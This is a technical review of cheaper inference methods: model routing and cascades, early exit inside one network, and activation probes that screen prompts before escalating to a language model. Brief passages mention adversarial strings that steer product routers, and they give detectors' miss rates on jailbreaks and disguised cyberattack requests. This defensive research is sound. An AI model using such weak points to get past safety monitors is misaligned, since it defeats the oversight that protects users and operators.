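In tests with three, five and 11 models, cascade routing beat the better of routing and the threshold cascade by 0.7 to 3.0 points. The gains were generally smaller when the estimates were noisier. The low-noise results are of little practical use because Bouchard's real signals had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.80 after the cheap model answered, closest to the medium- and high-noise rows. In the high-noise row, the threshold cascade did worse than the random mix.

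Dekoninck and colleagues then used estimates that a real system could compute, with one important exception described below.

| Test | Random mix | Routing | Threshold cascade | Cascade routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench, ten agents | 40.5 | 40.5 | 38.5 | 54.2 |
| SWE-Bench, five agents | 38.6 | 39.4 | 45.9 | 51.0 |
| Qwen maths and code models | 45.2 | 58.2 | 47.0 | 58.2 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 74.3 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 75.5 |
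| Gemma, multiple choice | 61.7 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 64.8 |
| Llama, written reasoning | 79.1 | 79.3 | 79.2 | 79.9 |
| Gemma, written reasoning | 54.1 | 58.4 | 56.2 | 59.7 |

SWE-Bench tests whether AI agents can fix real bugs in open-source software. The router's only inputs were the length of the bug report and the project it came from, and it did no better than the random mix with ten agents and barely better with five. The cascades could run tests on each proposed fix, but the plain threshold cascade still did badly with ten agents. Each test result is pass or fail, so a threshold can only accept every first attempt or keep escalating until something passes, even on bugs that no remaining agent is likely to fix. A fixed-order cascade that also estimated the later agents' chances scored 53.2, so most of the gain came from stopping when those agents were unlikely to succeed, and only one point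 came from choosing the order freely.

However, these cascades checked fixes with SWE-Bench's own test cases, which are also used to score the fixes. A developer with a new bug doesn't have those tests. Tests written for that bug would sometimes pass a bad fix or reject a good one, so the SWE-Bench figures are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast of the developer's results.

Routing did best with the Qwen models, two specialised in mathematics and two in programming, where it beat the threshold cascade by 11 points. The router received each question's difficulty rating and the name of the benchmark it came from. Telling maths from code is easy in practice, but live requests don't arrive with difficulty ratings. The cascade judged finished answers using little more than whether the models agreed.

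The Llama and Gemma tests, which relied on token probabilities, are closest to what most operators have. Cascade routing scored 0.4 to 1.3 points higher than the better of the two simpler designs. On multiple choice with Gemma, the threshold cascade scored seven points below the random mix.

### Router benchmarks from 2026

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared routers on a common set of questions and models. In its main cost test, the routers chose among 13 large models on ten benchmarks, and the baseline was GPT-5, the most accurate single model in the pool. The best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5 in relative terms, or matched its accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several others failed to beat it. The commercial router OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, but it chose from its own list of models, so the comparison tests the whole product,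 not just its routing.

FrugalGPT and HybridLLM also had difficulty cutting costs without losing accuracy. In a later test on the same benchmark, HybridLLM's scores were identical to GPT-5's on all ten tasks, as they would be if it sent every question to GPT-5 and so saved nothing. FrugalGPT's cascade was 1.2 points more accurate than GPT-5 but cost almost exactly as much, whereas its best result in 2023 was a 98% saving.

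The better routers seem to learn something fairly crude. In a separate test with 20 small models, Li and colleagues found that the leading routers performed about as well as picking the best model for each benchmark. They had trouble with questions that few models could answer. On the 410 questions that at most three of the 20 models got right, two of the leading routers were correct only 23% to 25% of the time, compared with at most 15% for picking a model at random.

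In the later test, *RLCascadeRouter*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a cascade router by reinforcement learning. At each step the router either stops or calls another model, up to three calls in total, and its reward depends on final accuracy and total cost. They argue that predicting answer quality is the wrong training goal, because a large prediction error is harmless if the choice stays the same, while a small one can change the choice.

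Their system cost 34% less than Avengers-Pro, the strongest router in the benchmark, at an accuracy of about 59%, and 21% less at about 67%. Second calls probably contributed little to the first saving, because at a nearby setting with almost the same cost, the trained system had stopped making them and had become an ordinary router. Their system also receives a label for the benchmark each question comes from, whereas Avengers-Pro groups questions by their text, so part of their system's advantage may disappear on unlabelled traffic.

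### Routing by group, then escalating

*Cluster, Route, Escalate*, first released in June 2026 and expanded in October, combines the two designs in a simpler way. It groups training questions by similarity and assigns each group to the model with the best balance of errors and cost. Groups that the cheaper models handle poorly go straight to a strong model. For the remaining groups, a small classifier checks each answer and escalates those it labels wrong.

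The main test used 201 telecommunications mathematics problems, four groups and nine models. The researchers measured cost as time on their own GPUs while serving 32 requests at once. These are the results with routing limited to 25 milliseconds per token of output:

| System | Accuracy | Time per token | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing only | 64.7% | 20.4 ms | 182 s |
| Routing and escalation | 67.4% | 21.5 ms | 194 s |
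| FrugalGPT's method | 54.8% | 22.8 ms | 44 s |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning, alone | 67.3% | 29.0 ms | 214 s |
| Gemma4-26B without reasoning, alone | 66.3% | 26.3 ms | 36 s |

The hybrid matched the accuracy of Qwen3-30B, the model it escalates to, with 26% less time per token. But Gemma4-26B was about as accurate and finished each request more than five times faster, because it writes much shorter answers. It also needs only one GPU, while the hybrid keeps three models loaded on three GPUs. When the researchers limited time per request instead, the hybrid mostly used Gemma4-26B and reached 62.3% accuracy at 28 seconds per request. An operator with this workload might reasonably skip the router and run Gemma4-26B alone.

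With a tighter limit of 20 milliseconds, escalation raised accuracy from 58.9% to 64.2%. Escalating the same number of answers at random would have reached 62.5%, so about two thirds of the improvement came from using the strong model more often. The classifier added the other 1.7 points, which could have been due to chance. It did clearly better than random escalation on multiple-choice telecommunications questions, by 3.0 points, and on competition mathematics, by 6.1. But on the mathematics, escalating the longest answers first worked just as well and needed no classifier.

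The best assignment also depends on the hardware. Running each model on two GPUs sped up some models much more than others, and the same time limit then produced different assignments on all three benchmarks.

### Routers in products

ChatGPT is the best-known case of a router that its operator partly withdrew. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that could send harder questions to a slower reasoning model. The launch drew complaints, which Goldman (2025) described in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. On 11 December, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan, who then got the fast model unless they chose otherwise (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*).

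*OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) reports that the router raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months, but reduced the number of daily users, who preferred quick answers to better ones. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept the router. This doesn't show whether the router chose well, but it does show that whether a router saves money depends on the baseline. This one cost less than sending everything to the reasoning model, but more than letting free users choose for themselves. Gizchina's *OpenAI Is Removing ChatGPT's Text Limits Next Week* (2026) reported that August that these users would get a new default model and a "Think" button for deeper answers, which leaves the choice to them.

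Amazon sells routing as a cloud service. Its router predicts how well each model in a family would answer a request and chooses between them, according to AWS's *Understanding intelligent prompt routing in Amazon Bedrock*. *Amazon Bedrock Intelligent Prompt Routing* advertises savings of up to 30% without loss of accuracy. AWS News Feed's *Use Amazon Bedrock Intelligent Prompt Routing for cost and latency benefits* (2025) reports savings of up to 56% in internal tests, with about 85 milliseconds of added delay. Amazon measured those savings against always using the largest model in the family, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's copy of the announcement, so a customer who already used the smaller model for most requests would save less, or nothing.

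A product router also chooses a model based on text that users control. Moslem and Kelleher describe attacks that add a string of characters to a request to push it towards the more expensive model. They also cite evidence that routers trained on human preferences can send jailbreak attempts to weaker, less safe models.

### Choosing between the designs

Routing is the better choice when the operator can tell from the request which model will do well, as with specialists in different subjects, or when a cascade would escalate so many requests that most of the first answers would be wasted. A cascade is better when answers are much easier to judge than requests, as with code that the operator can test, and when the cheap model costs so little that its discarded answers don't matter. Combining the two makes sense if the operator can predict that some groups of requests will be too hard for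 the cheap model and can detect its mistakes on the rest. With ordinary confidence scores, combining them has gained about a point, which may not justify maintaining both.

To find out which case applies, an operator can run every candidate model on a few hundred or more labelled requests from its own traffic. It can use half of them to fit a router, a cascade and a combination of the two, and the other half to compare these at equal cost with the best single model and a random mix of models. The router should also beat a simple rule that assigns one model to each subject, since the published routers do little better than that.

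If the router and the cascade both reach the accuracy the operator needs, the operator can put the s and e from the test into the inequality at the start of this section to see which is cheaper. If users are waiting for answers, the comparison also has to include time per request on the operator's own hardware.

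## Tests of stopping early inside a single model

A cascade of separate models discards the earlier model's computation whenever it escalates an item. Early exit keeps that computation by placing the stages inside one network. Each layer of a language model takes the previous layer's output as its input. An exit head, usually a small classifier, produces an answer from the output of an intermediate layer. If the head's confidence is above a threshold, the system returns that answer and skips the remaining layers. Otherwise, the computation continues from the same layer.

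Suppose an exit head sits a fraction f of the way through the network, and a share e of items continues past it. Leaving out the cost of the head, the average cost as a fraction of running the whole network is

f + e × (1 − f).

With the head a quarter of the way through and 30% of items continuing, the network does 47.5% of the full computation on average. A separate small model with the same computation and escalation rate would bring the total to 55%, because escalated items run through both models in full. But a separate model can be much smaller than that. If it needed one-fiftieth of the large model's computation, the total at the same escalation rate would be only 32%. Early exit uses more computation than the full network only if the heads need a lot of it, but it can't save more than 1 − f, where f is the fraction of the computation done before the head, and very early layers often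 give poor answers.

### One label per input

Early exit is simplest in classification because each input needs only one decision, and no later step depends on the output of the skipped layers.

In *BranchyNet*, Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017) added exits to three image-recognition networks and trained them together with the rest of each network. An image left at an exit if the entropy of the predicted probabilities was low, meaning that nearly all the probability was on one label. On handwritten digits, 94% of images left LeNet, a small network, at the first exit, and the network ran about five times faster with no loss of accuracy. On small colour photographs, a 110-layer network ran 1.9 times faster, but its accuracy fell from 80.7% to 79.2%.

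In *DeeBERT*, Xin, Tang and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to BERT, an early language model with 12 layers in its base version. They trained the model for a task, froze it, and then trained an exit head for each earlier layer, so the last layer's accuracy did not change. For a loss of 0.6 points of accuracy, stopping early cut the time needed to judge whether film reviews were positive by 40%, but cut the time needed to judge whether one sentence follows from another by only 11% on RTE, a small and difficult test.

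Xin and colleagues also compared early exit with DistilBERT, a smaller fixed model that takes about 40% less time than BERT. On film reviews, DistilBERT lost 1.4 points, so early exit was the better way to save that much time. On MNLI, a larger test of sentence inference, the two methods were nearly equal, with early exit losing 3.9 points for a 37% saving and DistilBERT losing 4.5 points for 40%. Combining the predictions of several layers did not help much, because the layers tended to make the same mistakes.

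### Gaps in the memory

A model that generates text has to choose the layer at which to stop for each token. Each layer also stores its results for every earlier token in the key-value cache and reads them when processing a new token. If one token exits at layer 10, layers 11 and above store nothing for it, so those results are missing when a later token goes deeper.

In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) filled in the missing memory entries by copying the exit layer's output to the skipped layers and computing each layer's entries from the copy. The skipped layers can do this in parallel, which is much faster than running them in order. To test the method, known as CALM, they used an idealised rule that stops at the first layer whose top token matches the last layer's. On news summaries, a T5 model with eight decoder layers then used an average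 of 1.53 layers per token. Its ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, was 38.24, compared with 38.32 at full depth. Copying the memory entries instead of recomputing them for each layer cut the score to 23.02.

A real system must decide whether to stop before the last layer's answer is available. The best practical signal for this decision was the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. Schuster and colleagues chose the stopping threshold by fixed-order testing, which kept the expected loss within a set tolerance with 95% confidence. They made the threshold stricter at the start of a text because an early mistake can affect every later token.

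Summarisation ran 2.0 times faster with a tolerance of two points on a 100-point scale, and 3.5 times faster with a tolerance of five points, which is a lot for a model that scores 38. Answering questions about a passage ran only 1.6 times faster, although the model used just 1.65 of its eight decoder layers on average. The answers averaged five tokens, so the model spent much of its time reading the passage, which this method doesn't speed up.

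These speed-ups are estimates of time on Google's TPU chips. The same signal roughly doubled the arithmetic the decoder did per token on summaries, because it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary after every layer. The chip can do this while the next layer is running, so the user gets the answer sooner, but the operator doesn't necessarily use less computation. *An Efficient Inference Framework for Early-exit Large Language Models* (2024) reproduced the trade-off between quality and speed on summaries with T5 models of 8 and 12 layers.

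Other repairs have their own drawbacks. *FlexEE* (2026) describes masking, in which deeper layers ignore any token whose entries are missing. *River-LLM* (2026) reports that masking was the slowest method it compared, because the model had to run more layers to make up for the lost information. A system can also recompute missing entries when a later token needs them, which uses some of the computation saved by exiting early, or restrict where later tokens may exit so that they don't need missing entries.

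Generating some tokens at full depth also keeps the text coherent. When a 24-layer model in *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) produced every token from layer 12, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 1.70 to 178, and its output typically stayed coherent for only about eight tokens. The system therefore has to run the full network regularly, which the paper gives as the reason speed-ups from this kind of early exit are modest.

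### Why batching reduces the gain

Operators usually process many requests together, because reading a layer's weights from memory often takes longer than applying them to a few more items. The deeper layers have to run if even one item in the batch needs them. If each item independently has an 80% chance of exiting halfway, an item processed alone skips the deeper half of the network four times in five. In a batch of 16, the chance that every item exits halfway is 0.8¹⁶, or 2.8%, so the system nearly always has to read every weight.

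Teerapittayanon et al. and Xin et al. both measured their speed-ups while processing one item at a time. Teerapittayanon et al. warned that larger batches would reduce the benefit.

A serving system can instead hold back the items that need more layers until it has enough of them to fill a batch. The held items wait longer and take up memory. *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (2025) describes a scheduler of this type that never forces a token to exit when its own head has decided against it. The scheduler raised the throughput of Llama-2-70B by a factor of 2.2 when 90% of tokens exited a quarter of the way through and 40% of the system's guesses were right. By the formula above, that exit pattern needs 32.5% of the full computation, which would allow a factor of 3.1 if batching added no overhead. The pattern is demanding because it requires skipping two thirds of all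 layer computations.

### LayerSkip

Ordinary training scores only the last layer's predictions, so the earlier layers may not produce usable ones. In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) examined one programming prompt and found that Llama 1 7B needed 23.45 of its 32 layers for the average token. A perfect exit rule would have saved only about 26% of the computation, even if the rule itself required none. In some cases the right token ranked first at layer 7, fell from first place around layer 22 and returned to it a few layers later.

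Their remedy was to change the training. They skipped layers at random, the later ones more often, and scored the predictions of intermediate layers as well as the last. The results differed sharply between multiple-choice questions and open-ended ones:

| Llama 2 13B | Full depth, ordinary training | Half depth, ordinary training | Half depth, LayerSkip training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 55.2% | 49.2% | 52.9% |
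| NaturalQuestions (open-ended) | 31.5% | 0.6% | 4.4% |

A multiple-choice answer is one token chosen from four, while an open-ended answer takes several tokens, each chosen from thousands, and one wrong token can cause errors in the rest.

Half-depth answers to open-ended questions were too poor to use as final output, even after the new training, so Elhoushi and colleagues used them as drafts. The model writes several tokens using only its early layers, then runs the remaining layers on all of them at once and keeps the tokens before the first one that differs from the full model's output. It reuses the drafts' memory entries, so no gaps arise. This made generation 1.34 to 2.16 times faster, depending on the model and task, with the output quality of the full network. Every token in the final text still passes through every layer, and rejected drafts add computation, but checking several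 tokens together takes less time than producing them one by one.

### The re-test of March 2026

Most of these speed-ups came from models that are now old. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) asked how many layers newer models could skip without special training. They used 100 prompts from each of several benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The models generated answers of up to 1,024 tokens, always selecting the most likely next token.

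Their exit rule was idealised. For each token, they ran the whole model and applied its output head to every layer, which gave each layer a score for every token in the vocabulary. The rule exited at the first layer whose scores had a high enough cosine similarity to the last layer's. For each model and benchmark, they searched for the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while losing at most five points of accuracy.

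| Model | MMLU, full depth | MMLU, early exit | Layers skipped | GSM8K, full depth | GSM8K, early exit | Layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 41% | 38% | 4.69% | 21% | 17% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 54% | 52% | 0.18% | 37% | 33% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 76% | 73% | 0.32% | 85% | 82% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 24% | 24% | 0% | 53% | 53% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 39% | 0.10% | 54% | 51% | 0.62% |
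| GPT-OSS-20B | 74% | 69% | 7.26% | 61% | 57% | 4.48% |

For Llama3-8B on MMLU, skipping 0.18% of layers amounts to skipping one layer about every 17 tokens. Even the 7.26% for GPT-OSS-20B would barely offset the computation added by the exit heads. Qwen2-7B's MMLU result reveals little about early exit because its 24% accuracy is no better than guessing among four options. The model also skipped no layers on GSM8K, where it answered 53% of problems correctly.

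These figures are an upper bound only for the exit rule that Wei and colleagues used, although they treat them as a more general one. Their rule required similar scores across the whole vocabulary, which can keep the computation going long after the top token has stopped changing. When a model always writes its most likely token, exiting early changes the text only if the top token at that point differs from the full model's. The idealised rule in CALM used that test.

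The answer format matters too. In the LayerSkip experiments, the ordinary Llama2-7B fell seven points on MMLU, from 46.0% to 38.9%, when it skipped half its layers. In the re-test, it could skip less than 5% of its layers without losing more than five points. The results probably differ because Elhoushi and colleagues only compared the four answer options, while Wei and colleagues let the model write freely and took the option from its text.

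The LayerSkip results nevertheless support the claim that newer models are harder to stop early. On the same four-option test, stopping Llama3-8B at half depth cut its accuracy from 66.5% to 27.6%, barely above guessing. Both groups of researchers suggest longer training as the reason. Meta trained Llama 3 on several times as much text as it used for Llama 2, and Wei and colleagues found that the middle layers of Pythia-12B, an open model, became less like its last layer as training went on. Tuning Qwen3-4B to follow instructions also delayed the point at which its intermediate scores approached the final ones.

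Other parts of the explanation fit the data less well. Wei and colleagues compared more models using a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of layers skipped with the similarity to the last layer. The score fell from 0.52 for Llama2-7B to 0.46 for Llama3-8B, but rose from 0.36 to 0.51 between the second and third generations of Qwen models. They also conclude that mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of each layer for a given token, suit early exit less well than ordinary ones, but the highest score, 0.59, went to a mixture-of-experts model, GPT-OSS-20B. Larger models generally scored higher, so a large model may be able to skip more than the table suggests, since most of the models in it are small.

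The main omission in Wei and colleagues' tests is training for early exit. A LayerSkip version of Llama3-8B, which has this training, scored 0.54, well above the ordinary version's 0.46, but they did not measure how many layers it could skip within the accuracy limit. In the LayerSkip experiments, the training lowered Llama3-8B's MMLU accuracy at full depth from 66.5% to 60.5%. Even with this training, the model reached only 38.1% at half depth.

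### Reading fewer sentences as well

A small classifier trained on a model's middle layer can show much more of what that layer contains than the model's own output head, which was trained to work with the last layer. Hůla, Adamczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Two-dimensional early exit optimisation of LLM inference*, trained one such classifier for each layer of four open models and tested them on customer reviews of at least ten sentences. In an unmodified Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier after the tenth of 32 layers came within two points of the best layer's accuracy on reviews of computer games. Accuracy in the unmodified models usually peaked about halfway through the layers and then declined slightly, so the upper half usually didn't help with this task.

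Their method, released in April 2026, can also stop reading before the end of the text. It feeds in a review one sentence at a time and uses more of the model's layers with each sentence. For a review of ten sentences and a model of 32 layers, the first sentence goes through three layers. The second goes through six, and the first catches up to the same depth. All the sentences read so far therefore have entries in memory at every layer in use, which avoids the gaps left by token-by-token exits. At each step, a classifier predicts the review's label. If the difference between its top two probabilities passes one threshold, the method adds that difference to a running total for the top label. It stops when one label's total passes a second threshold.

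Stopping early reduces both the number of layers used and the amount of text read, so the two reductions multiply. If processing one sentence in one layer counts as one operation, the full computation takes 320 operations. Stopping about halfway through both, after five sentences and 15 layers, takes 75 operations, or about a quarter of the total.

The table gives speed-ups for Llama-3.1-8B with a permitted loss of two points. The fixed-layer baseline processes the whole review and always stops at the first layer that is accurate enough. The LayerSkip results also use a fixed layer, without drafting.

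| Reviews | Unmodified, fixed layer | Unmodified, two-dimensional | Fine-tuned, fixed layer | LayerSkip | Fine-tuned, two-dimensional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer games, 2 labels | 3.2 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Mixed topics, 3 labels | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Amazon products, 5 labels | 2.9 | target missed | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The two-dimensional method was clearly better than LayerSkip on the task with two labels, about equal with three and worse with five. When a loss of four points was allowed, it was 2.2 times as fast as LayerSkip on game reviews and equally fast on Amazon reviews. Fine-tuning the model for the task raised accuracy but reduced the method's advantage, because it made the classifiers less accurate in the early layers and on the first few sentences.

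An exit rule that decides for each review could improve on the fixed layer by letting easy reviews leave sooner, so the fixed layer is not the best that any layer-based exit rule could achieve, as Hůla and colleagues describe it. Using the fixed layer amounts to using a shortened model. The comparison also lacks a baseline that reads only the first few sentences. The speed-ups count operations, not time, because the method would need specially written GPU code to run efficiently.

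A smaller model is again a serious alternative. Hůla and colleagues also fine-tuned ModernBERT Large, which has about a twentieth as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B. On the three-label reviews, it reached 78%, against 80% for Llama. An operator who could accept that two-point loss would save far more than a factor of 2.2 by switching to ModernBERT. On game reviews, ModernBERT reached 87%, against 97% for Llama, so early exit in the larger model has an advantage there.

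### Probes that add terms when needed

The same design works inside a detector that already needs little compute. A linear probe multiplies each of a model's internal values by a weight and adds up the results. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extend the probe with terms based on products of two internal values, then three, up to five. They train the terms one at a time and freeze the earlier ones, so the detector gives a usable score after any number of terms.

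The detector screens a prompt by computing the linear part first. It then adds terms one at a time, only while the estimated probability of harm stays within a band around 50%. The operator chooses the width of the band.

Oldfield and colleagues tested the detector on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many disguised attacks. They measured F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. The linear probe scored 86.9 and the full detector 88.5 when both used the internal states of Gemma 3 27B at layer 40. Stopping early often matched the full detector while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe. Across four models, each tested at its best layer, the extra terms raised F1 by 0.04 to 1.35 points. The gain was larger on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts that the detector had not trained on. There the full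 detector had a false positive rate of 8.0% and recall of 82.2%, compared with 12.5% and 78.7% for the linear probe.

Reducing the parameters from about 1.4 million to little more than 5,400 saves little computation. Running all the terms takes about 1.4 million multiplications per prompt, or roughly 0.005% of what Gemma performs for a single token, so an operator could compute every term for every prompt without noticing the added computation. The extra terms are therefore worth having for their accuracy, and stopping early would matter only if the later terms required far more computation.

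### Where early exit still pays

Early exit is most useful for a classification task with few labels, where a trained head on a middle layer is nearly as accurate as the whole model and a small separate model is not. The game reviews are such a task. If the same middle layer is accurate enough for almost every input, the operator can remove the layers above it and needs no exit rule. A fixed depth also works with batches of any size, because every item stops at the same layer. Exits that vary by item are worthwhile when items differ widely in difficulty and the system handles them one at a time, as a phone or a camera might.

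Skipping layers outright has little support for text generation with current models. The usable form is to draft with the early layers and check with the rest, which shortens the user's wait but takes at least as much computation as before. An operator is more likely to save money on generated text by using a separate, cheaper model, which can cost a fiftieth as much as the large one and doesn't leave gaps in the large model's memory.

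## Detection tests: activation probes backed by a language model

The first stage of a cascade can be an activation probe instead of a separate model. A probe takes little compute because it reads internal states that the monitored model computes anyway. Each state is a list of several thousand numbers, and the model produces one for every token at every layer. Several research groups have tested probes as a first stage, with a language model handling the requests that the probe can't clearly classify.

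### How a probe works

A linear probe, the simplest kind, takes the states from one layer, usually near the middle of the model, and scores each token by a weighted sum of the numbers in its state. It then averages the scores. For a request of n tokens with states x₁ to xₙ and weights w,

score = (w · x₁ + w · x₂ + … + w · xₙ) / n.

A standard function turns the score into a probability. To train the probe, a developer runs the model on labelled requests, stores its states and fits the probe's weights to the labels, without changing the model.

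If a state has 5,000 numbers, the probe performs 5,000 multiplications per token. A language model that uses 20 billion parameters for each token performs about 20 billion, so c₁/c₂ in the cost equation is practically zero.

A probe performs surprisingly well for the compute it uses. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, and the company later put a probe at the front of the filter described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). But a probe needs access to the model's internal states, which a company using a model through an ordinary API doesn't have. Each probe also works with only one model, so a developer has to train a new probe when the model changes.

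### Combining the token scores

Averaging token scores works badly when a short harmful passage sits inside a long request. Suppose 20 consecutive harmful tokens score +5 each and all other tokens score −1. In a request of 100 tokens the average is 0.2, just above a threshold of 0. In a request of 10,000 tokens it is −0.99, so the probe does not flag the request. Taking the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens gives 5 in both cases. But a long request has many stretches of ten tokens, so a harmless one is more likely to score highly by chance.

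Developers call this step pooling and have tried many versions of it. An attention probe computes a weighted average and learns how much weight to give each token. For Gemini, Google's language model, Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that computes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. They trained the probes below on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, mostly computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

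| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention over the whole prompt | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention within windows (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The plain average missed nearly every attack, as in the example. The moving average caught the attacks but raised many false alarms. Training on long prompts also solved the problem. An ordinary attention probe trained that way missed only 1.3% of long attacks, but its training cost 22 times as much.

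### Recall at a low false positive rate

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether probes can recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice, which is a broader task than finding harmful requests. GPT-4o wrote the training examples by inventing situations and then producing messages in varied styles and languages. The researchers tested the probes on about 6,500 conversations from six other collections, including medical notes, mental health discussions and records of AI models using software tools. GPT-4o labelled these conversations too, and the researchers discarded the ambiguous ones.

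The probes used activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. Unlike in the long-prompt tests, pooling methods that took account of every token did best, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on its whole context. The best probe had an average AUROC above 0.91, comparable to that of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and used about a millionth of their computation.

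At a false positive rate of 1%, though, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model caught 55%. Neither is good enough for a detector that blocks users directly. If one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, the probe would produce 430 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones in a million conversations. The probe is more useful as a first stage, where a false positive only triggers one call to a language model. An operator can then accept a false positive rate of 20% or more, at which the probe's recall is much higher.

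Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it substantially, and with more examples it outperformed Llama-3.3-70B given only a prompt. The researchers didn't fine-tune the language models on the same examples, so the comparison favours the probe. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so a detector could score well just by copying GPT-4o's labelling of "high-stakes", although human checks mostly agreed with those labels.

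### Which items to escalate

The cascade in McKenzie and colleagues' tests ranks all conversations by probe score and escalates a fixed share, those nearest the median, to the language model. It averages the two scores for each escalated conversation and keeps the probe's score for the rest. If the probe gives 0.55 and the language model 0.95, the final score is 0.75. Averaging performed more consistently than replacing the probe's score with the language model's.

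With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as the second stage, escalating 40% of conversations worked as well as running that model on all of them. Across several second stages, the cascade reached the same performance with a half to a third of the computation. It didn't outperform the strongest second stage, Llama-3.3-70B, but came close with much less computation.

The median rule depends on how the researchers built their test sets. Exactly half of the conversations were high-stakes, so the median score fell near the boundary between the two classes, where the probe is least certain. Real traffic isn't evenly split. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and the probe ranks nearly all harmful requests in its top 5%. A rule that escalates the middle 40% takes the requests between the 30th and 70th percentiles, and almost all of those are plainly harmless. The rule would have to escalate the middle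 90% of traffic just to reach the 95th percentile, where the top 5% begins.

Setting the band by score instead of rank fixes this. It also makes the two- to threefold saving a poor guide for a detector of rare events, where the uncertain region may hold a small part of the traffic and the saving could be much larger.

### The Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues used such a band to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The task is difficult because harmful requests look much like the questions that security staff and students routinely ask. The training set was small, with 1,969 attacks and 1,206 harmless prompts. The test sets deliberately differed from it and included long prompts, conversations over several turns, published jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and attacks disguised by another language model.

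To compare detectors with one number, the researchers took a weighted average of their error rates, with weights of 50 for the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, 5 for the miss rate, and 2 for the false positive rate on harmless security questions.

| Detector | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Published jailbreaks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
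|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.6% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 16.0% | 20.9% | 10.6% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7% | 11.4% | 27.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| Linear probe, plain average | 1.1% | 13.7% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |

When the probe escalated about 8% of prompts to a language model, the weighted error was lower than with either the probe or the language model alone. Escalating more prompts than the optimum raised the error again. According to the study, the cascade with Flash also beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

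The 8% escalation rate and the one-fiftieth cost don't quite fit together. If the probe is nearly free and all prompts are the same length, escalating 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything, and a cost of one fiftieth would mean escalating only 2%. Either the one-fiftieth figure comes from a setting with fewer escalations, or the escalated prompts were much shorter than average, which is possible because the collection includes prompts of a million tokens. Neither escalation rate is a forecast for real traffic, because more than a third of the test prompts were attacks.

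The cascade's gain in accuracy over Flash is also uncertain. Most of the settings compared had overlapping error bars, and the researchers chose the best ones from a curve drawn from the test data. The evidence for the large saving is much stronger.

Gemini 2.5 Pro costs more than Flash but was the worse second stage at every cost level, even though the researchers left out the cost of its reasoning. Pro raised fewer false alarms but missed nearly twice as many short attacks. It flagged 6.7% of short harmless security questions, compared with 14.1% for Flash, so an operator with many customers in security might still prefer it. Operators have to test the candidates on the task, because a higher price isn't evidence of a better second stage.

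### Why a cascade can beat both of its stages

An invented example shows how the gain arises. Out of 1,000 prompts, the probe is confident about 900 and unsure about 100.

| | Probe's errors | Language model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 900 prompts, probe confident | 9 | 18 |
| 100 prompts, probe unsure | 40 | 15 |
| Total | 49 | 33 |

A cascade that escalates only the 100 prompts about which the probe is unsure makes 24 errors, 9 by the probe and 15 by the language model. That is fewer than either stage makes alone, which requires the language model to be worse than the probe on the prompts about which the probe is confident. If the language model made only 5 errors on those prompts, it would make 20 in total on its own, and the cascade would save money without improving accuracy. That may be what happened with Llama-3.3-70B in McKenzie and colleagues' tests. With weaker language models, the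 combination did better than either part, even when the language model alone was worse than the probe, which suggests that the two made different mistakes.

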